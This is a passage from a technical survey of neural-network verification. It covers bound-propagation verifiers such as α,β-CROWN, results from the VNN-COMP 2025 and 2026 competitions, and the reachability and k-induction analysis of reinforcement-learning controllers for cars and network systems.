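Reluplex searches for an input that satisfies the query and reports UNSAT if it finds none. The verifiers that overtook it first calculate an upper bound on the output over the whole input region, and they search only if that bound is too loose to answer the query.

### Interval bounds

The simplest way to get such a limit is interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for every input. It computes the lowest and highest possible values of each weighted sum in the first layer, using the same rule that Reluplex applies to the rows of its tableau. A ReLU unit turns a sum between l and u into an output between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and the next layer starts from those ranges. This takes about as much work as running the network twice, so it is fast even with millions of weights.

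Marzari and colleagues consider a property violated when every output within the bounds is unsafe. If the bounds contain no unsafe outputs, the property holds. If they contain both safe and unsafe outputs, the result is inconclusive and the verifier needs tighter bounds.

Intervals are often too loose because they ignore how the units' values are related. The two-unit network from the Reluplex paper computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When x lies between −1 and 1, intervals give an upper bound of 2, which the output could reach only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

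### Linear bounds

A verifier can preserve these connections by writing each bound as a formula instead of a number. Suppose an unstable unit has the sum x, which lies between a negative l and a positive u, and the output y. The graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line between its two endpoints, so

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The verifier can bound an unstable ReLU unit from below with the line y = αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Stable units are already linear and need no approximation.

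For the two-unit network, this formula gives the same limits as in the Marabou 2.0 example, which add up to an upper bound of 1. That bound is exact and requires no split. Marabou 2.0 passes such limits to a linear solver, but here a verifier can just add them.

The same bound shows that the second-layer unit with the sum f₁ + f₂ − 1.5 is always inactive, although using intervals alone would classify it as unstable.

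In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output, which it writes as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each positively weighted unit with its upper line and each negatively weighted unit with its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier, and the verifier repeats the step until only inputs remain. It needs l and u for every unit to draw the lines, so it first runs the same procedure for each earlier layer in turn.

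The upper line is furthest from the true output where the unit's sum is 0, and the gap there is −ul/(u − l). The gap is 0.5 for a sum between −1 and 1, but only 0.095 for a sum between −0.1 and 1.9, a range of the same width. A unit whose range barely crosses zero therefore adds little error, although it still counts as unstable.

### How α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds

The most successful verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the program optimises. For the toy controller with track positions between 0.9 and 1, intervals gave an upper bound of 92 on the pedal value. Linear bounds give

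a(p) ≤ 920(p − 0.9) − 2000α(p − 0.954),

where α is the slope for the second unit, the only one with a negative weight. The right side is a straight line in p, so its maximum is at one of the two ends. It equals 108α at p = 0.9 and 92 − 92α at p = 1. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 92 and a slope of 1 gives 108, but a slope of 0.46 gives 49.68 at both ends, which is the best possible. In a real network, α,β-CROWN adjusts thousands of slopes together, by repeatedly moving them in the direction that tightens the bounds fastest.

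The true maximum is 1, so even the best slope leaves a very loose bound, and the verifier has to split. It can split on the second unit:

- If the unit is inactive, p is at most 0.954. The third unit is then inactive too, and the first outputs at most 0.001, so the pedal value is at most 1.
- If the unit is active, p is at least 0.954. The first unit is then active too, and the upper line for the third gives a bound that falls from 1 at p = 0.954 to 0 at p = 1.

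One split therefore proves that the pedal value cannot reach 2, which interval bounds over the whole region could not do.

The split was easy to use because it just limited p. With more inputs, a split limits a combination of them, which separate ranges for each input cannot express. The β in the name refers to the program's way around this. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the output is x₁ + x₂, and the verifier is looking at the case in which a unit with the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 is inactive. The ranges alone give an upper bound of 2. But the unit's sum is at most 0 in this case, so subtracting β times the sum, for any β that is at least 0, cannot lower the expression:

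x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

With β = 1, the right side equals 1. The program has one multiplier like β for each split and optimises the multipliers together with the slopes, so it can use the splits without calling a linear solver.

Bound propagation also suits graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast at doing the same calculation on many sets of numbers. Each case needs the same matrix multiplications with different limits, so a GPU can bound a large batch of cases at once. Simplex is much harder to run this way, because each pivot depends on the previous one and different cases need different pivots.

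Two further techniques reduce the number of cases. The first is cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that every real solution obeys but the relaxation does not enforce. α,β-CROWN can derive them from cases it has already ruled out. Suppose it has shown that no violation exists with units 3 and 7 both active. If *on* is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, as in the mixed-integer encoding, every remaining violation must satisfy

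on₃ + on₇ ≤ 1.

The relaxation also allows fractions, such as 0.9 for both units, and the inequality excludes them.

The second technique, Clip-and-Verify, was introduced in 2025 and discards parts of a case that cannot contain a violation. For instance, if a linear bound limits the pedal value to at most 5p − 4, the value can reach 0.8 only where p is at least 0.96. The verifier can then drop the positions from 0.9 to 0.96 and compute tighter bounds for the units over the remaining positions. According to the team, this cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half in one application to control systems.

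α,β-CROWN can also bound tanh, sigmoid and other curves. It can therefore handle a rule that limits steering plus pedal, for which Reluplex would need a linear condition that does not exist. Completeness is less automatic than in Reluplex, however. Marzari and colleagues point out that some bound-propagation methods are complete only if they branch exhaustively or fall back on a linear-programming solver.

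### SMT search without the simplex core

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, keeps the SAT engine of an SMT solver and uses it to choose the states of the ReLU units. To check whether a violation is still possible, it replaces Reluplex's extended simplex with an abstraction of the network that bounds the output for the chosen states. It also uses Gurobi to solve linear problems.

When the bounds rule out a violation, NeuralSAT identifies which choices were responsible and adds a logical clause that excludes that combination. If units 3 and 7 cannot both be active in a violation, the clause is "unit 3 is inactive or unit 7 is inactive". This expresses the cutting plane above in a form that a SAT engine can use. The engine will not try that combination again, whatever the states of the other units.

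NeuralSAT came second in the 2025 verification competition, solving 2,437 queries to α,β-CROWN's 2,575. SMT-style search is therefore unlikely to be what limited Reluplex. The result does not isolate the effect of replacing simplex, because NeuralSAT also runs on a GPU and draws on years of later research.

### The 2025 competition

Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, and one withdrew. Marabou was not among the remaining seven. The table lists the tools by overall score and gives the number of queries each one answered, as Kaulen and colleagues report it under the stricter of their two rules for counterexamples.

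| Tool | Aircraft networks (186) | SAT-ReLU (100) | Lattice networks (32) | All regular benchmarks (2,699) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 100 | 32 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 100 | 32 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 59 | 32 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 183 | 100 | 32 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 110 | 18 | 17 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 186 | 44 | 18 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 161 | 10 | 32 | 1,439 |

SobolBox's totals include UNSAT answers that rest on sampling, so they are not proofs.

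The aircraft queries cover the ten properties from the Reluplex paper, with the first four now checked on all 45 networks. They include the five on which Reluplex timed out. Each query had a time limit of 116 seconds, so the three tools that answered every query each needed at most six hours in total, whereas Reluplex took about ten days to produce 166 answers.

Typical times were far below the limit. On the first few proofs in the competition's list, nnenum took between 1.3 and 2 seconds, α,β-CROWN about 8 and NeuralSAT about 18. Startup probably accounts for much of this time, since the organisers measured an overhead of 0.9 seconds for nnenum and about 6 for each of the others. Better hardware helped, but it cannot explain all the progress since 2017. nnenum had no GPU, although it had 64 virtual processors.

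The SAT-ReLU networks encode random 3-SAT formulas, much like the networks in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Each formula has up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, so the largest networks can have 700 ReLU units in their one hidden layer. Three tools answered all 100 queries. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result, because formulas with 100 variables are small for modern SAT solvers. PyRAT found satisfying inputs for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

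The lattice networks are the same sizes as those that Ferlez and Shoukry tested, and some have tens of millions of parameters. Five general-purpose verifiers answered all 32 queries without the special algorithm that Ferlez and Shoukry wrote for this architecture. nnenum and NNV each found all 17 counterexamples, but nnenum proved only one of the other 15 properties and NNV proved none.

### Wrong answers

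A fast verifier is of little use if its UNSAT answers can be false. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for this with 50 queries, each containing a counterexample that its designers hid. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT wrongly reported UNSAT on 12 queries and CORA on 18.

On a set of 200 queries about CIFAR-100 image classifiers, NNV reported proofs for 190, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. The total exceeds 200, so at least 19 queries got contradictory answers. Strict scoring did not reveal the conflict, but when Kaulen and colleagues allowed a rounding tolerance of one millionth in checking the counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. The cause may be that one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

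α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers in 2025, but it too calculates with floating-point numbers. The organisers name mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a long-term goal. Until then, a designer who needs a certificate that a separate program can check may still prefer Marabou with proofs, even though it is slower.

### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools took part in 2026, again without Marabou. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN won again, answering 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries. It had one incorrect result or missing counterexample. NeuralSAT dropped to fourth place, with 2,637 answers and 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT's description lists the same code version as in 2025, so newer tools and different benchmarks may explain the drop.

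A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108 answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It combines bound propagation, optimised slopes and GPU-based branch and bound with several older methods.

SuperSimple, another newcomer, searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones, but it never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. Splitting probably accounts for much of the difference in proofs. However, SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and recorded results on only 17 of the 24 regular benchmarks, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of splitting.

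The 2026 competition also introduced a query format that allows several copies of a network in one query. The smoothness property for the car's steering needs two copies, and the old format could not express it directly. Two of the new benchmarks use the new format for queries about the aircraft networks.

### Large networks that are easy and small ones that are hard

α,β-CROWN's results in 2025 show how poorly the number of parameters predicts difficulty.

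| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 7 layers of 250 | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| Relusplitter networks | 13,000 to 625,000 | 5 to about 3,000 | 171 of 220 |

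VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table. Some of its queries change a single pixel, and others change every pixel. Small changes to an image are likely to leave most units stable. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero because their designer stacked separate computation paths into one fully connected network.

The success rates depend partly on the choice of queries. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain linear bounds could verify. The success rate of 129 out of 200 therefore covers only the harder images, and it would be higher if all images were included.

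Relusplitter makes the clearest case against counting parameters, because it makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. It does this by making stable units unstable. Suppose a unit is always active because its sum z lies between 1 and 3. A designer can replace its output with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which equals z for every value of z. The sums of the two new units lie between −1 and 1, so one stable unit has become two unstable ones. The benchmark mixes altered networks with their originals, which include some of the aircraft networks. nnenum, which had answered every query about the original aircraft networks, answered only 24 of the 220.

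Small networks can also be hard to verify if the query covers a large region. In a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, each network has at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs, but a proof has to cover the whole state space. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN answered all 12 queries, while NeuralSAT answered 10 and NNV answered three.

### Training a network so that it is easier to verify

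A designer can train a network to have fewer unstable units. One method calculates interval bounds around each training example and adds a penalty when those bounds allow a wrong answer. Training can lower the penalty by keeping the weights small and the units' sums away from zero, and both changes make units more stable. For the driving actor, the penalty could apply whenever the upper bound on the pedal value at the edge of the track exceeds 0.8.

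Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with a method of this kind. In the benchmark, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 queries per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change to the image alters the classification.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
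|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training for larger changes made timeouts rarer, even though each query covered a region four times as wide in every direction. Part of this drop is an artefact, because the network trained for larger changes was 26 percentage points less accurate and a misclassified image needs no proof. If all the timeouts came from correctly classified images, the rate among those images still fell from 7.9 per cent for the standard network at 2/255 to 2.3 per cent at 8/255.

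Width also mattered at 2/255, where the verifier timed out more than twice as often on the wide network as on the standard one. The wide network's certified accuracy was lower, although it classified more images correctly. At 8/255, the extra width made almost no difference to the timeouts. This fits the view that extra units slow verification only if they are unstable.

Verification is still slow with such training. α,β-CROWN failed to resolve 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, and at 1,000 seconds each, these alone took about 35 days of computing time.

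Most of this research concerns image classifiers, but CORA's developers have also trained reinforcement-learning agents to be easier to verify. Training a DDPG actor this way would mean optimizing it for the bounds as well as for the critic's value estimate, which might make the car slower.

### Policies that choose among discrete actions

Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers on reinforcement-learning policies. Besides the aircraft networks, they use three tasks: CartPole, in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole; LunarLander, in which it fires a spacecraft's engines to land; and Dubins rejoin, in which an aircraft must rejoin a formation. All the policies are fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a fixed list of actions. The queries are single-decision properties, which test whether sensor noise can change the chosen action.

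Many of the tools performed similarly on the aircraft networks but differently on the other tasks. Bound propagation consistently beat exact solvers as the number of queries grew, and α,β-CROWN and a similar tool, ModelVerification.jl, scaled well across the tasks. Marzari and colleagues plot the running times without giving the policies' layer sizes, so their comparison can be used to rank the methods but not to determine how large a network each one can verify.

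Mapping all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action is harder than finding just one. On a vertical collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map them. PREMAP, which uses linear bounds, mapped 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds.

| Task | Share of the unsafe region that PREMAP mapped | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 75.5% | 32 seconds |
| LunarLander | 75.1% | 85 seconds |
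| Dubins rejoin | 78.7% | 656 seconds |

A sampling-based method covered 90 per cent of the region for Dubins rejoin in 66 seconds, but with an error of 0.3 per cent. PREMAP had no errors on any of the tasks.

### What this means for a DDPG actor

The survey's comparison does not cover DDPG, TD3 or SAC actors because they normally output continuous actions. No such actor appears in the benchmark descriptions of the 2025 and 2026 competition reports either. In principle, bound propagation can handle continuous actions, since a limit on the pedal value is a simpler condition than a ranking of several actions.

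One competition benchmark comes fairly close. Its controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. To keep the number of inputs small, the benchmark's designers attached a second network that generates the images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two values that vary the surroundings. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters, compared with 130,000 in the original DDPG actor. For each query, a tool must determine whether the controller's output stays close to a given linear formula within part of the input space. In 2025, six of the seven tools answered all 60 queries.

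The driving actor, however, has 29 inputs and perhaps 1,800 ReLU units. The image classifiers with seven layers of 250 units have the closest number, 1,750. α,β-CROWN answered 85 per cent of the queries about these classifiers in 2025, and the 2026 competition allowed an average of only 30 seconds per query. But those queries cover small changes to an image, and only 22 of the 153 answers were proofs.

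The benchmark with the closest number of inputs is a pair of text classifiers that take 30 each. α,β-CROWN resolved all 1,080 queries about them within 20 seconds each, but these networks have only one hidden layer of 128 units. Checking the rule for the edge of the track would involve about as many inputs as the text classifiers have and about as many units as the image classifiers have. It would also cover ranges of speed and road shape much wider than a small change to an image.

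## Why a whole trajectory is harder to verify than one decision

Most of the queries so far concern a single pass through a network, but the closed-loop rule covers 500 linked decisions, with the car moving between them. A verifier can put all the decisions into one large query, or take them one at a time and carry forward the set of states the car could be in.

### One copy of the network per step

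To check a whole trajectory in one query, the verifier unrolls it, copying the network once per step and adding constraints that link each copy's action to the next copy's input. For an actor with 1,800 ReLU units, ten steps give a query with 18,000 units, and 500 steps give 900,000. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* that with t copies of a network of n units, the worst case rises from 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units to 2ᵗⁿ.

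If x₁ to xₖ are the inputs to the successive copies, the query asks whether any values satisfy

I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ)).

I is true for the permitted starting states, T for pairs of states in which the second can follow the first, and B for states that break the rule. In the driving example, B is true when the car is at the edge and the actor sets the pedal to 0.8 or more. A SAT answer gives a complete run that ends in a violation. An UNSAT answer rules out violations in the first k states but not in later ones. This method is called bounded model checking.

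The query describes the environment through T, where most verifiers accept only linear constraints combined with "and" and "or". A car's motion and sensors rarely fit this form. For example, calculating the distance a range finder measures to a straight wall requires dividing by the cosine of an angle that depends on the car's heading. A designer can replace the exact relation with looser linear limits, so that T allows everything the car can do and some things it cannot. An UNSAT answer is still a valid proof, but a SAT answer may describe a run the car could never make.

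The worst case of 2ᵗⁿ can be very pessimistic. Let p be the track position, and suppose that a steering controller changes it at each step by

u = −0.5 ReLU(p) + 0.5 ReLU(−p).

This equals −0.5p, so the car halves its distance from the centre line at every step. Ten steps involve 20 ReLU units and about a million combinations. But if the verifier assumes that p is at least 0 at the first step, p stays at least 0 at every later step because each position is half the previous one, so a single split determines the state of all 20 units.

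### Unrolling in practice

*Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) presents Verily, a tool that sends queries of this kind to Marabou. The paper applies Verily to three controllers for computer systems: DeepRM, which schedules jobs in a data centre; Pensieve, which picks the resolution for the next few seconds of a video; and Custard, which sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet.

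Verily's results covered only paths of length k = 2, the shortest possible. Kazak and colleagues asked whether the Custard controller could get stuck at a low sending rate on an otherwise empty link. They searched for readings at which the neural network leaves the rate unchanged, so that the same readings return at the next step. This search involves only one pass through the neural network, and Verily proved in about a minute that no such readings exist. Eliyahu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Verily's, later acknowledged that the Verily results amount to ordinary single-pass verification.

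The environment can complicate even a short query, as it did for Pensieve. Pensieve's inputs include the download time and throughput of recent pieces of video, and the product of the two must equal the size of the piece. Marabou could not express a product of two variables, so Kazak and colleagues ran 160 queries for each property, each with fixed download times. The queries took about 100 minutes in total. The researchers found counterexamples in which Pensieve did not choose the highest resolution even though the connection was excellent, and in 55 of them it chose the lowest.

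Eliyahu and colleagues extended the method to longer runs in a tool called whiRL, which also uses Marabou. They tested it on Pensieve, DeepRM and another congestion controller, Aurora. Aurora has 48 hidden units and takes 30 inputs, three measurements for each of its last ten decisions. It originally used tanh units, so the team retrained it with ReLU units and got a similar reward.

| Question | Units per copy | Steps | Units in the query | Answer | Time |
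|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can Aurora leave its rate unchanged forever in excellent conditions? | 48 | 10 | 480 | No counterexample | Seconds |
| Can Aurora keep failing to lower its rate despite heavy packet loss? | 48 | 8 | 384 | No counterexample | Hours |
| The same question | 48 | 9 | 432 | Open | Timeout after 24 hours |
| Can Pensieve stay at the lowest resolution on a fast connection? | 384 | 8 | 3,072 | Yes | Up to about an hour |
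| Can Pensieve keep choosing higher resolutions on a slow connection? | 384 | 8 | 3,072 | No counterexample | Up to about an hour |

The question about packet loss shows most clearly how verification time grows with the number of steps. With the same network and property, verification took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight.

The difficulty of an unrolled query also depends on more than its size. An Aurora query with 480 units took seconds, while one with 432 units timed out. The easy query fixes the ratio of data sent to data received at 1 for all ten past decisions, whereas the hard one allows any ratio of 2 or more. The Pensieve queries were even larger, but they also fixed one of the linked inputs, which shrinks the region to search.

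These controllers also have an unusually simple environment. Their inputs are mostly a sliding window over recent measurements, so T only has to shift the window by one place and let the newest measurement take any value within some range. This shortcut would not work for the racing car. If its next readings could vary freely, the model would let the car jump from the centre line to the edge of the track in 20 milliseconds, and nearly every query would return a spurious counterexample.

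### Proofs for runs of any length

Bounded model checking cannot show that a controller behaves well forever. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) addresses this with k-induction in its tool, whiRL 2.0. For the question about packet loss, the tool checks whether Aurora can fail to lower its rate in k consecutive states, without requiring the sequence to begin in a permitted starting state. An UNSAT result means that no run of any length contains k such failures in a row. If the result is SAT, the sequence may begin in a state that Aurora never reaches, so the tool repeats the check with a larger k. Between these checks, it uses bounded model checking to look for real violations.

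With k = 5, whiRL 2.0 proved that Aurora eventually lowers its rate whenever heavy packet loss persists. The query had only 240 units and took about 4.5 hours. The original whiRL had timed out at nine steps, and even an answer at nine steps would not have covered longer runs.

Another of the proofs conflicts with an earlier result. Eliyahu and colleagues found a counterexample with k = 2 in which Aurora kept lowering its rate in excellent conditions until it reached the minimum and stayed there. Amir and colleagues report a proof, also with k = 2, that Aurora always eventually raises its rate in those conditions. They describe the property as the one from the earlier paper and do not explain why their result differs. The two results cannot both be correct for the same network and constraints, but the teams may have used differently trained versions of Aurora.

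whiRL 2.0 proved in about 20 minutes that the Pensieve controller does not keep choosing the highest resolution when the connection is slow. The proof covers download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 second, and assumes that all eight recent pieces of video took equally long to download. It therefore does not apply to a connection whose speed varies.

whiRL 2.0 also lets the user declare some inputs irrelevant, which it calls abstraction. The tool then allows those inputs to take any value in their range, and a proof for this larger set of states also holds for the real system. Amir and colleagues did this with the inputs that tell DeepRM how busy the processors and memory are. They proved within seconds that when the queue contains five identical jobs, the network always prefers starting the second job to waiting, even if the machine is full. The original whiRL had already found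 cases in which DeepRM tried to start a job on a full machine, and the new proof showed that these were the rule, not exceptions.

### Carrying a set of states forward

Reachability analysis reuses one copy of the network at every step. It starts from the set of permitted initial states, computes every action the controller could take in those states, and then computes every state that could follow. Those states become the starting set for the next step. If no set contains an unsafe state, the closed-loop property holds for as many steps as the analysis covers.

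The exact sets of reachable states quickly become complicated, so most tools enclose them in simpler shapes. This is sound, but it adds states that the system cannot reach. The next step starts from the enlarged set and enlarges it again.

The steering controller from the unrolling example shows how fast the error can grow. Suppose the car's track position starts between −0.1 and 0.1. The correction u then lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and interval bounds on the network give exactly this range. If the tool adds the two ranges, it gets a new position between −0.15 and 0.15, although the true range has shrunk to −0.05 to 0.05.

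| Step | True range of positions | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 |
| 1 | ±0.05 | ±0.15 |
| 2 | ±0.025 | ±0.225 |
| 4 | ±0.006 | ±0.506 |
| 6 | ±0.002 | ±1.139 |

The true range halves at every step, while the computed range grows by 50%. After six steps, or 0.12 seconds in TORCS, the tool can no longer rule out that the car has left the track. Starting from a range ten times narrower delays this by only six steps.

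All of this error comes from adding the position and the correction as if they were independent. The computed limit of 0.15 pairs a position of 0.1 with a correction of +0.05, but the controller makes that correction only at −0.1. The bounds on the network add no error, because they are exact for any range of input positions.

A tool can avoid the error by writing both quantities in terms of the same variable. If the position is 0.1α, with α between −1 and 1, the correction is −0.05α and the next position is 0.05α. This is the idea behind star sets. A star set contains all states of the form

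c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ,

where c is a central state, each v is a direction, and the α values satisfy a list of linear constraints. A layer's weighted sums change only c and the directions. When a ReLU unit can be either active or inactive, the tool splits the star into two, one for each case. The result is exact for ReLU networks and linear motion, but the number of stars can grow at every step.

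### An emergency brake trained with DDPG

*Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai et al., 2019) uses star sets to verify a DDPG-trained controller that brakes a simulated car as it approaches a stationary vehicle. The actor has two inputs, distance and speed, and two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units. Its output is a ReLU capped at 1, which is also piecewise linear, so the tool did not have to handle a tanh. A second network with 80 units converts the braking force into a deceleration.

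In each time step of 1/15 second, the distance falls by the speed times 1/15, and the speed changes by the acceleration times 1/15. Both updates are linear, so star sets can represent them exactly.

Tran and colleagues first tried older methods based on intervals and polyhedra. These methods lost the connection between the braking force and the car's speed, which are both inputs to the second network, and their errors grew very large after two steps. The researchers then used star sets to run the analysis for 50 steps in two ways. The exact method keeps every star. The faster method replaces all the stars with one box at the end of each step, so it preserves the connection between speed and braking within a step but loses the connection between the distance and speed that it carries forward.

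| Steps | Exact method | One box per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 163 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 50 | 831 seconds | 104 seconds |

With ten times as many steps, the exact method took 67 times as long, while the faster method took only ten times as long. The boxes added almost no error in the first 45 steps and very little in the last five. Boxes work here because the plant is well behaved. In the steering example, a tool could also use one box per step without harm, as long as it preserved the link between position and correction within the step.

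The safety property requires that full braking could still prevent a collision. Tran and colleagues proved it for 60 steps, or four seconds, for all starting distances between 97 and 97.5 metres and starting speeds between 25.2 and 25.5 metres per second. In a simulated run from a similar start, the car took 128 steps to stop, so the proof covers less than half of the manoeuvre. It shows that the car can still avoid a collision after four seconds, but not that the controller will do so.

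The team also searched for the highest starting speed at which the property holds for 50 steps. It was 26 metres per second at 90 to 100 metres from the obstacle, but only 4 metres per second at 10 to 20 metres. By their formula, a car travelling at almost 16 metres per second could stop within 10 metres under full braking. Some of this gap may come from the controller braking too late, and some from approximations in the analysis.

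This result shows that some controllers trained with DDPG can be verified. But this actor has 80 hidden units and two inputs, while the network that Verma and colleagues described has at least 1,800 units and 29 inputs.

### Larger controllers and nonlinear motion

In the same study, Tran and colleagues verified an adaptive cruise controller, which has to keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes. The cars' motion is slightly nonlinear and involves six state variables. They trained four networks to replace a conventional controller and checked each for 50 steps, or five seconds. They divided the starting positions of the car in front into ten intervals and analysed each one separately.

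| Hidden layers | ReLU units | Intervals proved safe | Average time per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 20 | 60 | 9 of 10 | 4 minutes |
| 5 layers of 20 | 100 | 10 of 10 | 5 minutes |
| 7 layers of 20 | 140 | 7 of 10 | 8 minutes |
| 10 layers of 20 | 200 | 5 of 10 | 46 minutes |

The analysis was inconclusive for the remaining intervals. Random simulations found no violations in those intervals, so approximation error may be the cause, although simulations cannot rule out a rare failure. The cruise-control problem later became a standard test in ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for verifying systems whose state changes continuously.

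Tran and colleagues also considered Sherlock, which was probably the fastest tool at the time. It had analysed a controller with 500 units over 50 steps in 18 minutes. Such figures are hard to compare because each tool's developers chose their own vehicles, starting sets and properties.

### A racing car trained with DDPG

The study closest to Verma and colleagues' case is *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), which verified controllers for the F1/10, a small autonomous car that races through hallways. The network receives distances from a laser scanner, much like the range finders in TORCS, and outputs a steering angle. To keep the problem manageable, the team fixed the throttle, which limited the car to about 2.4 metres per second.

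The property to verify is that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run around a right-angled corner. At ten readings per second, the run involves about 70 decisions. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units each. They use tanh units because the verifier, Verisig, handles smooth activation functions. Verisig rewrites the network as a system of the same kind as the car's equations of motion and analyses the two together.

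The car starts somewhere in a 20-centimetre range, which the team divided into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide. If the errors grew too large to prove safety, they tried pieces of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. They stopped an analysis that was still running after ten hours on the smallest pieces.

| Training method | Hidden layers | Laser rays | Controllers verified | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
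| DDPG | 64, 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.1 to 1.6 hours |
| DDPG | 128, 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 4.5 to 4.7 hours |
| TD3 | 64, 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 1.3 to 2.4 hours |
| TD3 | 128, 128 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 3.8 to 6.4 hours |
| TD3 | 64, 64 | 41 | 1 of 1, except for 2 of 100 pieces | 3.3 hours |
| TD3 | 128, 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – |
| TD3 | 64, 64 and 128, 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – |

The two wide DDPG controllers needed 100 pieces each, so verifying either controller took about 19 days of processor time. The pieces are independent, so the team could analyse many at once on an 80-core machine.

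Whether a controller can be verified also depends on factors other than its width. In a 2019 version of the study, Ivanov and colleagues reported that none of the three wide DDPG controllers could be verified, and that the analysis of one TD3 controller crashed. In both versions, verification failed for one of the small DDPG controllers but succeeded for some networks with twice as many units. Simulations showed that the DDPG controllers that were hard to verify reacted very differently to small changes in the starting position. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that a large, smooth network may be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

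The number of laser rays was a harder limit. Near a corner, a small uncertainty in the car's position can change which wall a ray hits, and the verifier has to follow each possibility as a separate path. Ivanov and colleagues describe the number of paths as growing exponentially with the number of rays. A full scan has 1,081 rays, while the largest set-up that Verisig could mostly handle had 41.

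These proofs also depend on how accurately the car and its surroundings are modeled. In the 2019 version, the team tested 12 controllers in a real hallway, running each ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. With them uncovered, some laser beams bounced away and the scanner registered open space where there was a wall. The TD3 controllers completed 54 of 60 runs safely in that condition, but the DDPG controllers completed only 22 of 60. Two small DDPG controllers that Verisig had verified were safe in zero and two of their ten runs, respectively, while the one it could not verify was safe in eight.

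The racing study covers a DDPG actor with 256 hidden units and 21 inputs over a whole manoeuvre, which weakens any general claim that such actors are too large to verify. It does not contradict Verma and colleagues' claim about their own network, which had at least seven times as many units and drove a car that also had a pedal, on a much more complicated track.

### Certificates that remove the horizon

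A certificate lets a verifier prove a property for runs of any length by checking a single step. One kind, a barrier certificate, marks off a set of states that contains every permitted start and no unsafe state. If no step leads out of the set, the system can never become unsafe. For the steering controller, the positions between −0.1 and 0.1 form such a set, because each step halves the car's distance from the centre. This argument covers unlimited time, whereas adding ranges failed after six steps.

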